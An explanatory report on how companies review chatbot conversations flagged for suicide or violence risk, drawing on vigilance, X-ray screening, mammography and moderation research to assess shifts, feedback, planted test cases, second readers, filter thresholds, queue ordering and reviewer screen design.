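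In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters. The ban does not help adults, but it leaves the filter and the reviewers with fewer vulnerable users to monitor, provided that the company can tell how old its users are.

According to Cox, OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users and instructs them to escalate anything "with potential safety concerns". The contractors can see whole conversations, and sometimes a summary of what the user has told ChatGPT before. This gives them more context than a reviewer who sees only a single flagged message.

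But the contractors are badly placed to catch a crisis in time. They have to summarize what the user wants and then compare several replies for accuracy, clarity and warmth, which leaves less attention for signs of danger. Unless OpenAI selects the chats for risk, crises will be about as rare as in ordinary traffic, which probably makes them easier to miss. The contractors don't see usernames, and software tries to remove personal details before they read anything. This protects users' privacy, but it means an alarmed contractor can only pass the case on and hope that someone else can find the user.

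### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first US laws on suicide risk in chatbot conversations. It applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough that some general-purpose chatbots may qualify. A company that runs one must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help.

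Neither law requires a person to read the conversation. A company can comply by sending an automatic message with a hotline number, although Insel doubts that many recipients call it. The laws therefore address whether a chatbot responds to a crisis its software recognizes, but do little about crises the software misses. They also do not require companies to tell anyone about a user who plans to attack others.

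From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it could easily mislead. A company with 100,000 referrals might have a good filter, or it might show the hotline number to everyone who mentions death. The count includes false alarms and leaves out missed crises, so regulators would need estimates of both to know whether the safeguards work.

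Lawsuits may influence companies more than these laws do, and could encourage either more human review or less. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases blame OpenAI because its staff knew about the danger and did not tell the police. A company could avoid such claims by reporting more readily or by arranging for its staff to know less. Raine's parents, by contrast, blame OpenAI because its software detected danger and nobody read the conversations. If courts accept both arguments, companies will have reason to read what their filters flag and to act on what they read. If courts accept only the first, a company may be legally safer if nobody reads the flagged conversations.

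### The missing figures

The companies have not published the basic facts that would let outsiders apply the research on monitoring to their reviewers.

| Missing figure | What is public | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the review queue | OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis | How strict the filter is, and how common crises are in the queue |
| Time per case | OpenAI's target of under one hour for reviewing a Trusted Contact case | Whether reviewers can read more than the flagged message |
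| Shift length | Nothing | How far detection might fall during a shift |
| Audited miss rate | Nothing | How many crises the filter and the reviewers miss |

OpenAI's one-hour target includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spend on each case. A conversation that waits 57 minutes and gets three minutes of review meets the target, as does one that a reviewer studies for most of the hour. OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets the target.

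Some of these figures could help people evade the safeguards, since someone who knew exactly which phrases the filter flags, or how high its threshold is, could word messages to avoid it. Disclosing shift lengths and miss rates carries much less of that risk. Gaggle's chief executive has publicly defended the pace at which its reviewers work, and a larger company could probably disclose its reviewers' pace too.

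The reviewers' miss rate would also be fairly quick to measure, because the crises they wrongly dismiss are all in the queue. In the worked example, a reviewer with a neutral criterion dismisses 8,548 conversations, of which 143 are crises. An auditor who overlooked nothing could expect to find ten of these crises by reading about 600 of the dismissed conversations, which would take 30 hours. Finding ten crises that the filter missed would take nearly 5,000 hours.

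## Tests of shifts, feedback, planted cases and second readers

A company whose reviewers dismiss too many crises could change their hours, tell them how well they are doing, plant test cases in the queue or have a second person read each conversation. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on people who search X-rays or watch simple displays. The best choice depends on whether reviewers are losing attention, demanding too much evidence or struggling to tell a crisis from a harmless chat. None of these changes would catch the 100 crises that the filter misses in the worked example.

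### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotation

Breaks should mainly reduce lapses. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, and *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the benefit of breaks as known and addresses only how to arrange them. Tests on people who inspect images for a living are less encouraging.

The European Union limits airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another task. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested this limit in a simulated 60-minute task. Some officers took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while others screened for the full hour without a break. Detection did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress but did not improve performance.

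A four-month field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), gave a similar result. In it, 22 officers at an international airport could screen bags for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, while another 19 officers kept to about 20 minutes. The first group's sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and the two groups detected almost the same share of artificial threats, 85.5% and 85.7%.

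Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when officers inspected many images a minute. In an earlier study at another airport, officers' hit rate likewise fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, but held steady at slower rates. A company may therefore gain more by relaxing its speed targets than by shortening sessions. Gaggle's reviewers, who were under pressure to judge five items a minute, worked at nearly the pace at which the officers' hit rate fell.

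The officers in the field study could stop whenever they liked, so the results may not apply to people who must screen for a full hour. On average, the officers said screening became difficult after 39 minutes and the best session length was 32 minutes. Differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

Breaks can also change a reader's criterion. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. But the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the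 200th case. The recall rate rose again after a break, and it rose more after a longer one.

The English experts therefore seem to have become stricter about what they reported without missing more cancers. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. If reviewers of conversations respond the same way, frequent breaks might keep them more willing to report but also lead to more false alarms. In both countries the experts chose their own breaks, and those who felt tired may have stopped before they began to miss cancers.

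Other tests of breaks are no more favorable. In *Face matching in a long task*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Their accuracy on pairs of different people fell from just over 80% to nearly 50%, and neither five-minute rests nor a change of desk prevented the decline. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that half to two-thirds of participants improved after a break, but one-third to two-thirds had improved during the work before it.

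Moving reviewers to a different desk doesn't change their task. The airport officers did change tasks, but they alternated this with ordinary breaks, so the field study can't separate the effect of rotation from that of rest. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of reviewing uses up a third of the working day, and one after every 40 minutes uses up a fifth, unless reviewers do other useful work in that time.

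### Periodic feedback

Telling people how well they are doing can prevent much of the decline in detection. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had students watch characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds, about one a second, and press a key for each zero but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. Everyone paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters, and some students then saw a score equal to their hit rate minus their false alarm rate.

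In the first experiment, with 595 students, discriminability (d′) fell clearly over nine minutes without feedback and hardly changed with it. The second experiment lasted 18 minutes and had 99 students. Robison and colleagues measured the decline as d_z, the average change in d′ divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. d_z was −1.09 without feedback and −0.40 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest can't explain the difference.

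In a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, the researchers found no benefit from feedback. These students scored much higher on tests of reasoning. When the researchers took reasoning scores into account, they found that feedback helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They had not planned this analysis, and the universities may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that feedback will do little for reviewers who already monitor their own performance well.

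Feedback also reduced the shift toward a stricter criterion in the second experiment. The researchers did not vary how clearly the zeros appeared, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent loss of discriminability came from lapses. Feedback may have helped people notice that their attention had drifted.

The method is hard to copy in crisis review because nobody knows the true status of most conversations. A company can ask experts to judge a sample, but reviewers would then learn to agree with the experts, including when the experts are wrong. Crises are also too rare for frequent feedback. The students saw 15 targets in about a minute and a half. The reviewer in the worked example would have to read for nine hours to encounter 15 crises, so the reviewer could get a score based on a similar number of targets only every day or two.

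Some kinds of feedback need no knowledge of the outcome. Robison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who periodically rated their own performance declined less, much like those who received objective scores. Even false scores have helped in several studies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes one in which researchers told people that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses. People became more willing to answer "yes" and found more of the rare targets. A company could hardly deceive its staff like this, but it could ask them to rate their own attention. It could also give feedback during training, when the answers are known. Soldiers who had practiced spotting improvised explosives with feedback did better later, when they received none, though their detection still declined over time.

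### Planted test cases

Airports solve the problem of unknown outcomes by adding artificial threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the officer that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that officers therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Managers can also use these images to measure each officer's hit rate. In the United States, officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

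*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not. But the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily find out how often threats must appear or which kinds work best.

Wolfe's group tried concentrating the practice in a short burst. People searched X-rays for rare guns and knives without feedback. Midway through, they searched a series in which half of the X-rays contained a weapon, and learned after each answer whether they were right. When they returned to the ordinary X-rays, they missed fewer weapons but raised more false alarms because they had become more willing to report a weapon.

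Becker and colleagues compared presenting test cases in a burst with spreading them through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students also saw 50 displays with feedback, either in a burst or at random intervals. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In two later experiments, scattered test cases raised the hit rate from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%.

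The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the gain for each letter grew with its share of the planted cases. Students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in planted cases. If a company planted only explicit statements about suicide, its reviewers might therefore get no better at spotting coded messages or plans to attack others.

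Planted cases can help even without feedback, apparently because they make targets seem more common. Without feedback, though, students improved only on the letter that made up 80% of the planted cases, while with feedback they also improved slightly on the other letter.

The method needs many planted cases, at least in this form. They made up one in six displays in the first experiment and one in four in the later experiments with two letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) compared planting with another use of the same effort, having two people read each mammogram. In its two laboratory experiments, a planting method designed to add no work for radiologists did not improve d′ over two readers.

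### A field experiment on labeling rare events

Epping, Caplin and four colleagues tested planted cases on a working commercial platform where people label images of white blood cells as cancerous (blasts) or harmless.

The researchers first reanalyzed two earlier experiments with university students, who knew how common blasts would be and received no feedback once practice ended. In one, 39 students judged sets in which blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the images. In the other, 57 students judged sets with 50% blasts and then sets with either 10% or 90%. Students missed a larger share of the blasts as blasts became rarer. When blasts made up 10% of the images, individuals missed 51% of them.

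Adding more people made this worse. The researchers repeatedly drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority verdict. Majorities generally made fewer errors than individuals, but at 10% prevalence they missed more blasts. If each person recognizes a blast with probability p, a majority of three independent people does so with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If people are so strict that most of them dismiss most targets, a majority vote will miss those targets too.

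The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. The researchers divided 290 participants among four versions of a contest. In every version, the platform treated the status of two-thirds of the images as unknown, and 20% of these were blasts. Participants got immediate feedback on the remaining third, which had known answers and determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of this third in two versions and 50% in the other two. Within each pair, participants answered yes or no in one version and estimated the probability of a blast in the other.

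When 20% of the test images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabeled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The share of blasts among the unlabeled images was the same in every version, so it can't explain the change.

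The prizes may partly explain it. Only the test images counted toward them, so a contestant who saw many blasts there had good reason to say "yes" more readily. A company that scores its reviewers on planted cases would create the same incentive.

Asking for probabilities also helped groups. If four people out of nine say "yes", the majority says "no", but an average of nine probabilities can preserve the doubts of people who leaned only slightly toward "no". Even these averages were too low. The researchers corrected them with a formula that changes a stated probability p into f:

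ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the test images, whose answers they knew. With α and β both at 1, for example, a stated probability of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

The correction worked for groups but not for individuals, as the results with 20% blasts among the test images show.

| Source of the verdict | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
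| Individuals, uncorrected | 35–40% |
| Individuals, each corrected separately | About 60% |
| Groups of nine answering yes or no | 28% |
| Groups of nine, each member corrected separately | About 55% |
| Groups of nine, members corrected and then the group average | About 9% |

The last method wrongly flagged only about 3% of harmless cells. Correcting each person separately made the results worse, perhaps because each had judged too few test images to give a stable estimate. Image classifiers trained on the labels reproduced much of the same error pattern.

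The experiment addressed strictness more than lapses or poor discriminability. It is good evidence that the composition of test cases can change how people judge other items in real work. But people looked at single cells, which specialists had already classified reliably, and getting nine judgments per conversation would be expensive. Epping and Caplin recommend keeping two sets of test cases, one with realistic prevalence to measure performance and another with more targets to counteract strictness.

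### The risks of planting crises

Reviewers who find a planted crisis may interrupt a colleague or begin an urgent report while the next person in the queue waits. Airports have a similar problem and rescreen every bag when the software has added a fake threat to its X-ray image. A crisis-review system would have to reveal the test before any message left the company. If reviewers saw many tests, they might also start to assume that real emergencies were probably tests.

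Frequent planting would add considerably to reviewers' work. If one in six items were planted, as in Becker's first experiment, the queue in the worked example would grow by 2,178 conversations and take 109 more hours to read. At one in 50, it would grow by about 222 conversations and take 11 more hours. The lower rate would raise the prevalence of crises only from 8.3% to about 10%, so it would be more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for changing it.

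Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes time. A reviewer who judges 140 items a day would need about 36 working days to receive 100 planted crises at that planting rate. If the reviewer caught 80 of them, the 95% margin of error would still be about eight percentage points.

Reviewers could also learn to recognize artificial conversations, which may have no earlier history or state the danger more neatly than a distressed person would. Their measured hit rate would then be higher than their real one. None of the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported noticing a planted mammogram, but those were real images. Real conversations would be more convincing too, though the company would need to protect the writers' privacy. It would also need to plant difficult harmless conversations, because otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by reporting everything.

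### Second readers

A second reviewer can catch crises that the first missed through a lapse. In the worked example, a reviewer with a neutral criterion misses 16% of the crises in the queue. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5%. If a report from either reviewer is enough, the pair finds 877 of the 900 crises, compared with 757 for one reviewer. False alarms rise from 1,585 to about 2,920.

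Some of this gain comes from being more willing to report. A single reviewer who relaxed their criterion until they raised 2,920 false alarms would find about 834 crises. Two readers therefore find 43 more crises than this lenient reviewer would, and the second reading takes hundreds of hours. The second reader could save time by reading only the 8,548 conversations the first dismissed, which would take 427 hours.

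If both people must agree before anyone acts, adding the second person reduces the number of crises found. The pair would find only 637, though with only about 250 false alarms. Gaggle's two-stage review has the same weakness, because the second reviewer never sees a crisis that the first one dismissed.

Reviewers' errors are also rarely independent, because some crises are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose again that half the crises are plain and half veiled, and that each reviewer misses 2% of the plain ones and 50% of the veiled ones. Each reviewer then misses 26% of all crises, and about 13% get past both, nearly all of them veiled. If their errors were independent, only about 7% (26% squared) would get past both.

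The same thing happens in visual search. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people saw each display twice. In displays with two clearly visible targets, they missed a target both times in 4.8% of cases, about as often as expected if the errors were independent. When one of the two targets was faint, this rose to 17.8%. These were repeated attempts by the same person, and two people with different training might share fewer misses.

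Laboratory studies of double reading disagree. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, found a benefit, but Wolfe's group did not find that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers in Kunar's laboratory mammogram task. It also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. Similarly, one reviewer might look only for suicide risk and another only for threats to others.

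Double reading brings modest gains in medical practice. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compared the two methods for 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers, compared with 137 for single reading, and led to 44 more recalls. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the readers' errors had been independent, the share would have risen to about 87%. Some of the cancers may have been invisible at screening, so no reader could have found them. The choice of second reader also mattered. Two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected.

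In the English trial whose data Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used, the second expert read each batch in reverse order so that the two experts would tire on different cases. This did not improve cancer detection.

People may also read less carefully if they expect somebody else to check, and Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of crises would together miss 16% if their errors were independent, which is no better than one careful reviewer who misses 16%. They would miss more if they shared blind spots. Companies can reduce the risk by hiding the first decision from the second reader, which most of the English screening centers did not do.

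### The strain of reading about crises

The baggage studies measured the stress of long monitoring sessions, but their material was harmless. The officers who could work for up to an hour reported no more distress than the others and felt more engaged, perhaps because they controlled when to stop. By contrast, the reviewer in the worked example would encounter almost 12 real crises in a seven-hour day of reading, or about 2,500 in a year of 220 working days.

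Distress could lead reviewers to skim the most painful passages, or make them so worried about missing someone that they report almost everything. Experienced staff might also leave, and their replacements would need time to learn the work. The experiments on breaks, feedback and planted cases did not measure any of these effects, so they cannot be used to set a particular daily limit on distressing material.

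Some measures that improve detection would increase reviewers' exposure to distressing conversations. Planted crises are distressing to read even if they are fictional, at least until the reviewer learns that they are tests. If two people each read the entire queue, both read all 900 of its crises. Limiting exposure would require more staff. If reviewers could read flagged conversations for only half of each day, a company would need twice as many reviewers to keep up, though each would encounter half as many crises.

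### A sample shift

A seven-hour shift could begin with half an hour of practice and discussion, followed by eight reading sessions of up to 40 minutes, separated by ten-minute breaks. In the table, "similar work" means that researchers tested the element, or something close to it, on people doing real screening or labeling. None of the tests involved AI conversations.

| Element of the shift | Evidence | Reason to include it |
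|---|---|---|
| Sessions of up to 40 minutes, which reviewers may end early | Similar work | Airport officers' hit rate held steady except at high workload |
| No target for conversations per hour | Untested | Officers' hit rate fell over time when they worked fast, but nobody removed a target |
| Ten-minute breaks | Laboratory only | They reduced officers' distress, though not their misses |
| Ten minutes of practice in which half the cases are crises, with feedback | Laboratory only | Similar bursts reduced misses but increased false alarms |
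| Varied planted cases with immediate feedback | Similar work | Airports use them, and test images changed the judgments of labelers |
| One planted crisis in every 50 items | Untested | It limits the delay to real cases |
| A weekly score for hits and false alarms on planted cases | Untested | Scores every minute or two helped some students |
| Probability ratings in place of yes or no | Similar work | They reduced misses when labelers worked in groups |
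| A separate second reading of dismissed conversations | Untested | Double reading of all mammograms finds more cancers |
| Rereading recent decisions after missing a planted crisis | Untested | Errors can come in clusters |
| A daily limit on distressing material | Untested | It is a precaution for the reviewer's health |

*Error-prone states in visual search* analyzed several experiments and found that errors often followed soon after other errors, especially when people received no feedback. So if a reviewer misses a planted crisis, the conversations just before and after it may be worth rereading.

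At three minutes per item, each reviewer would judge about 104 real conversations a day. A service with a million conversations a day would need about 105 reviewers for the first reading, compared with 78 if they read continuously for seven hours. A second reading of everything they dismissed would need about 82 more. Those 82 people would find about 120 additional crises a day if the two readers' errors were independent, but far fewer if the mammography results are a better guide.

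## Tests of alert thresholds, queues and screen design

Better shifts and second readers can't help people whose conversations never reach reviewers. A company can send reviewers more of these conversations by lowering the filter's threshold, the score above which it flags a conversation for review, but reviewers then have more to read. The company can also change the order in which reviewers read conversations and what they see on screen.

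### Choosing the filter's threshold

A filter can catch nearly every crisis if its operator accepts enough false alarms. In one test, five clinicians labeled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Researchers then gave a language model five sets of instructions, each making it more likely to raise an alarm than the last. From the least sensitive version to the most, the share of crises missed fell from 87% to zero, while false alarms rose. The second most sensitive version caught 98.9% of crises.

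The perfect score does not show that the filter would catch every crisis. If the 98.9% reflects a single miss, about 90 of the segments were crises, and a filter that misses 3% of crises could catch all 90 by chance. The model's mistakes also clustered in segments on which the clinicians disagreed, so some of its "misses" may have been conversations that a competent clinician would also have dismissed. Catching everything could also add a lot of reading time, since each additional percentage point of false alarms would add about 500 hours in the worked example.

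Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, chose its threshold by asking six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review to avoid missing one crisis (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023, *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*). They settled on 20, which means a message is worth flagging if its probability of being a crisis exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%.

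Patients sent 102,471 messages during the month-long test in 2022. A list of common crisis phrases picked out 9,795 of them, and a statistical model selected which of these to show to crisis specialists. The system caught 97.5% of known crises, and 66% of its alerts identified real crises. These rates imply about 25 alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly.

The true hit rate may have been lower, because other staff handled the messages that the system did not flag, and Swaminathan and colleagues counted a miss only if someone noticed the crisis and reported it to the specialists. The false alarm rate was much higher in an earlier test, which included many messages from the week before a patient's crisis. In that test, the model wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless messages. In ordinary use, it wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless messages that contained a listed phrase.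 A company therefore needs to set its threshold using ordinary traffic rather than a collection of difficult cases.

The next table applies Cerebral's ratio and two others to the million conversations in the worked example. It assumes that the filter's scores for crises and harmless conversations form two bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless conversations worth reading to avoid one miss | Crises flagged, of 1,000 | Conversations in the queue | Reading time |
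|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 764 | 2,700 | 135 hours |
| About 150 (the original filter) | 900 | 10,890 | 545 hours |
| 1,000 | 964 | 36,500 | 1,830 hours |

Moving from the first row to the second takes about three hours of reading for each additional crisis found, and moving from the second to the third takes about 20 hours. A company that would pay for 20 hours of work to find one more person in danger should choose the third row, provided that it can hire enough reviewers. If it can't, the larger queue would only make everyone wait longer.

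The definition of a crisis can change the size of the queue even more than the threshold does. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* applied two definitions of a broader category, mental health discussions, to the same 620,699 conversations. The narrow definition matched 0.21% of them and the broad one matched 4.90%. According to Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, companies have not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or on how a chatbot should respond. Two companies could therefore report the same hit rate while looking for different things.

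### Deciding what to read first

When reviewers can't read every conversation, the order in which they read strongly affects how many crises they reach. Ten reviewers who judge 1,400 conversations a day would reach about 116 of the 900 crises in the queue if they took conversations in order of arrival. The same reviewers, using the same filter, would reach about 670 if they started with the highest scores.

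Ranking by score disadvantages people whose distress is hard to recognize. The other 230 crises in the queue have lower scores, and if new high-scoring conversations arrive every day, reviewers may never get to them. A company could reserve part of each day for the conversations that have waited longest, but reviewers would find fewer crises in total.

Cerebral's system shows how much time ranking can save. Before it existed, patients waited over nine hours on average for a response to a chat message. Afterward, the median time until a specialist had assessed a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Other things may have changed too, but neither that nor comparing an average with a median could plausibly explain so large a gain. Specialists typically responded within a minute of an alert, and most of the remaining delay arose because the software checked for new messages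 only every ten minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues also report that Crisis Text Line used a model to cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

These services eventually read the low-priority messages too, which a large chatbot company can't do. Social networks face a problem closer to that of chatbot companies. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, each labeled by three people. About 0.29% were hateful. No automatic classifier they tried could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, but the best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores.

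The researchers then simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hatefulness with early likes, replies and shares. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, moderation prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. It meaningfully reduced exposure in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because the task is technically impossible.

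That conclusion may apply to crisis review, but the percentages don't. A tweet does more harm the more people see it, so Twitter's moderators can prevent much of the harm by removing a few popular ones. The 24.5% is a share of exposure, and the share of hateful tweets that the moderators found could be much smaller. A chatbot conversation has one user, so reviewers can't use popularity to decide which conversations to read first. The harm depends on how serious the danger is and how soon it will come. Reviewers should read a conversation with a 20% chance of a suicide attempt tonight before one that almost certainly contains passing thoughts of death.

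### Graded alerts and urgent queues

A graded alert shows reviewers how serious or urgent a conversation appears to be, not just that it passed the threshold. The company can then send the most urgent cases to a separate queue that is always staffed. Some researchers have begun to test software for this. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, had clinicians label 600 dialogues turn by turn, distinguishing early warning signs from confirmed crises. Existing models did markedly worse on these dialogues than on single texts because they were poor at tracking risk as it developed.

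Sorting crises by type may be easier for software. When Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter, it recognized all but one of about 125 messages about violence toward others, but failed to identify ten of about 120 about eating disorders. If each type of crisis had its own queue, some of the people who sent those ten messages might wait for the wrong specialist.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose four levels of review for alerts about cyberattacks on a submarine. Software would handle the least risky alerts alone and keep a record. A person would check one step of the software's reasoning at the second level, check all of it at the third, and call in outside experts at the fourth. When the crew was busy, fewer low-risk alerts would reach them. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design and warn that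 it could teach people to approve the software's decisions without thinking. To counter this, people would regularly have to review a sample of the alerts the software had handled alone.

Asking the person may be the surest way to find out how urgent a case is. Supportiv, a company that runs small online support groups, has a trained moderator in every chat. When its AI model flags a message, the moderator asks whether the user wants to kill themselves right now. Anyone who says yes, or can't confirm that they are safe, immediately gets links to crisis services.

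Supportiv's current and former employees analyzed 169,181 of these chats in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026). The AI detected suicidal thoughts before the moderator did in 81% of the active cases and 78% of the passive ones, in which users had no plan or immediate intent. Moderators followed up an average of 71 seconds after an alert. They noticed about a fifth of cases first, which suggests that having a person read the whole chat is useful. They may also have noticed the other cases without the AI, only later. Because the moderators' own judgments determined which cases counted, the study can't show how many cases both they and the AI missed.

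### A large trial of AI and human readers

The strongest evidence that software and people can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to two radiologists without AI or to AI-supported reading, where AI first gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

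With AI support, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two readers without it, and raised no more false alarms. The totals include cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one was due. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Their frequency matters because some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly to do harm. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading work.

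In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The AI score determined how much human attention each mammogram received, whereas a crisis filter determines whether a conversation receives any. A chatbot company that copied the trial would need a person to read every conversation.

Chatbot reviewers also differ from radiologists, who train for years and can learn from biopsies whether they were right. The reviewers may have far less training. They also seldom find out whether their judgments were correct, so companies can't easily repeat the trial's main measurement. A clinic that holds both its patients' conversations and their medical records could come much closer to repeating it.

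The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show whether the scores, the marks or the second readings helped most. Experiments on individual parts of the display are smaller, and most involve simpler tasks than judging a crisis.

### What to show on the screen

Highlighting suspicious passages can help reviewers detect harmful content. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested this in a real review queue at Google that covered more than 20 kinds of prohibited content. When a language model highlighted relevant passages, reviewers' hit rate and precision both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. If reviewers had only become more willing to flag content, their hit rate would normally have risen and their precision fallen, so the highlights seem to have helped them distinguish harmful content from harmless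 content.

Google's reviewers checked content against written policies, and many comments in the researchers' related tests were only a sentence or two long. In a long conversation, a highlight could save more time but also lead a reviewer to skim the rest. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the model's help could bias people toward agreeing with it. A test for crisis review should therefore include conversations where the software highlights the wrong message.

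Explanations can make that bias worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether product reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. In some versions, the advice came with an explanation, such as highlighting the words behind the AI's answer. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

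The two results are compatible. Google's highlights drew attention to evidence that a reviewer might have overlooked. In a short product review, people had probably already read the important words, so highlighting them mainly made the AI's verdict more persuasive. This would favor pointing to evidence without giving a verdict. Conklin and colleagues cite similar advice from a long-term study of security analysts who worked with language models.

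If the screen does show a score, reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing it. Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because people dislike changing an answer they have already given. Answering first did not make them take longer.

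Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice. One design required an initial decision before the advice appeared, another made people wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers under time pressure may look for ways around them.

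In crisis review, the best time to show a score may depend on how high it is. A very high score gives a reviewer who has judged a conversation harmless good reason to reread it. A low score is less useful to a reviewer who has already noticed a danger, because it might only lead them to drop a correct report. The screen could therefore show a score only when it is higher than the reviewer's judgment would suggest. No experiment described here tested this, and reviewers would soon learn that a hidden score is one that was no higher than their judgment suggested.

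Requiring a reason for each dismissal might have a similar effect to requiring an initial decision, since the reviewer has to stop and think, but the evidence is indirect. Telling Skitka's participants to verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and Bainbridge warned that people can fill in a log without taking in what they write. If reviewers chose a reason from a menu with "no risk found" as its first option, they would probably start selecting it out of habit. It would be harder to skip the reading if they had to identify the most worrying message and give a harmless explanation for it.

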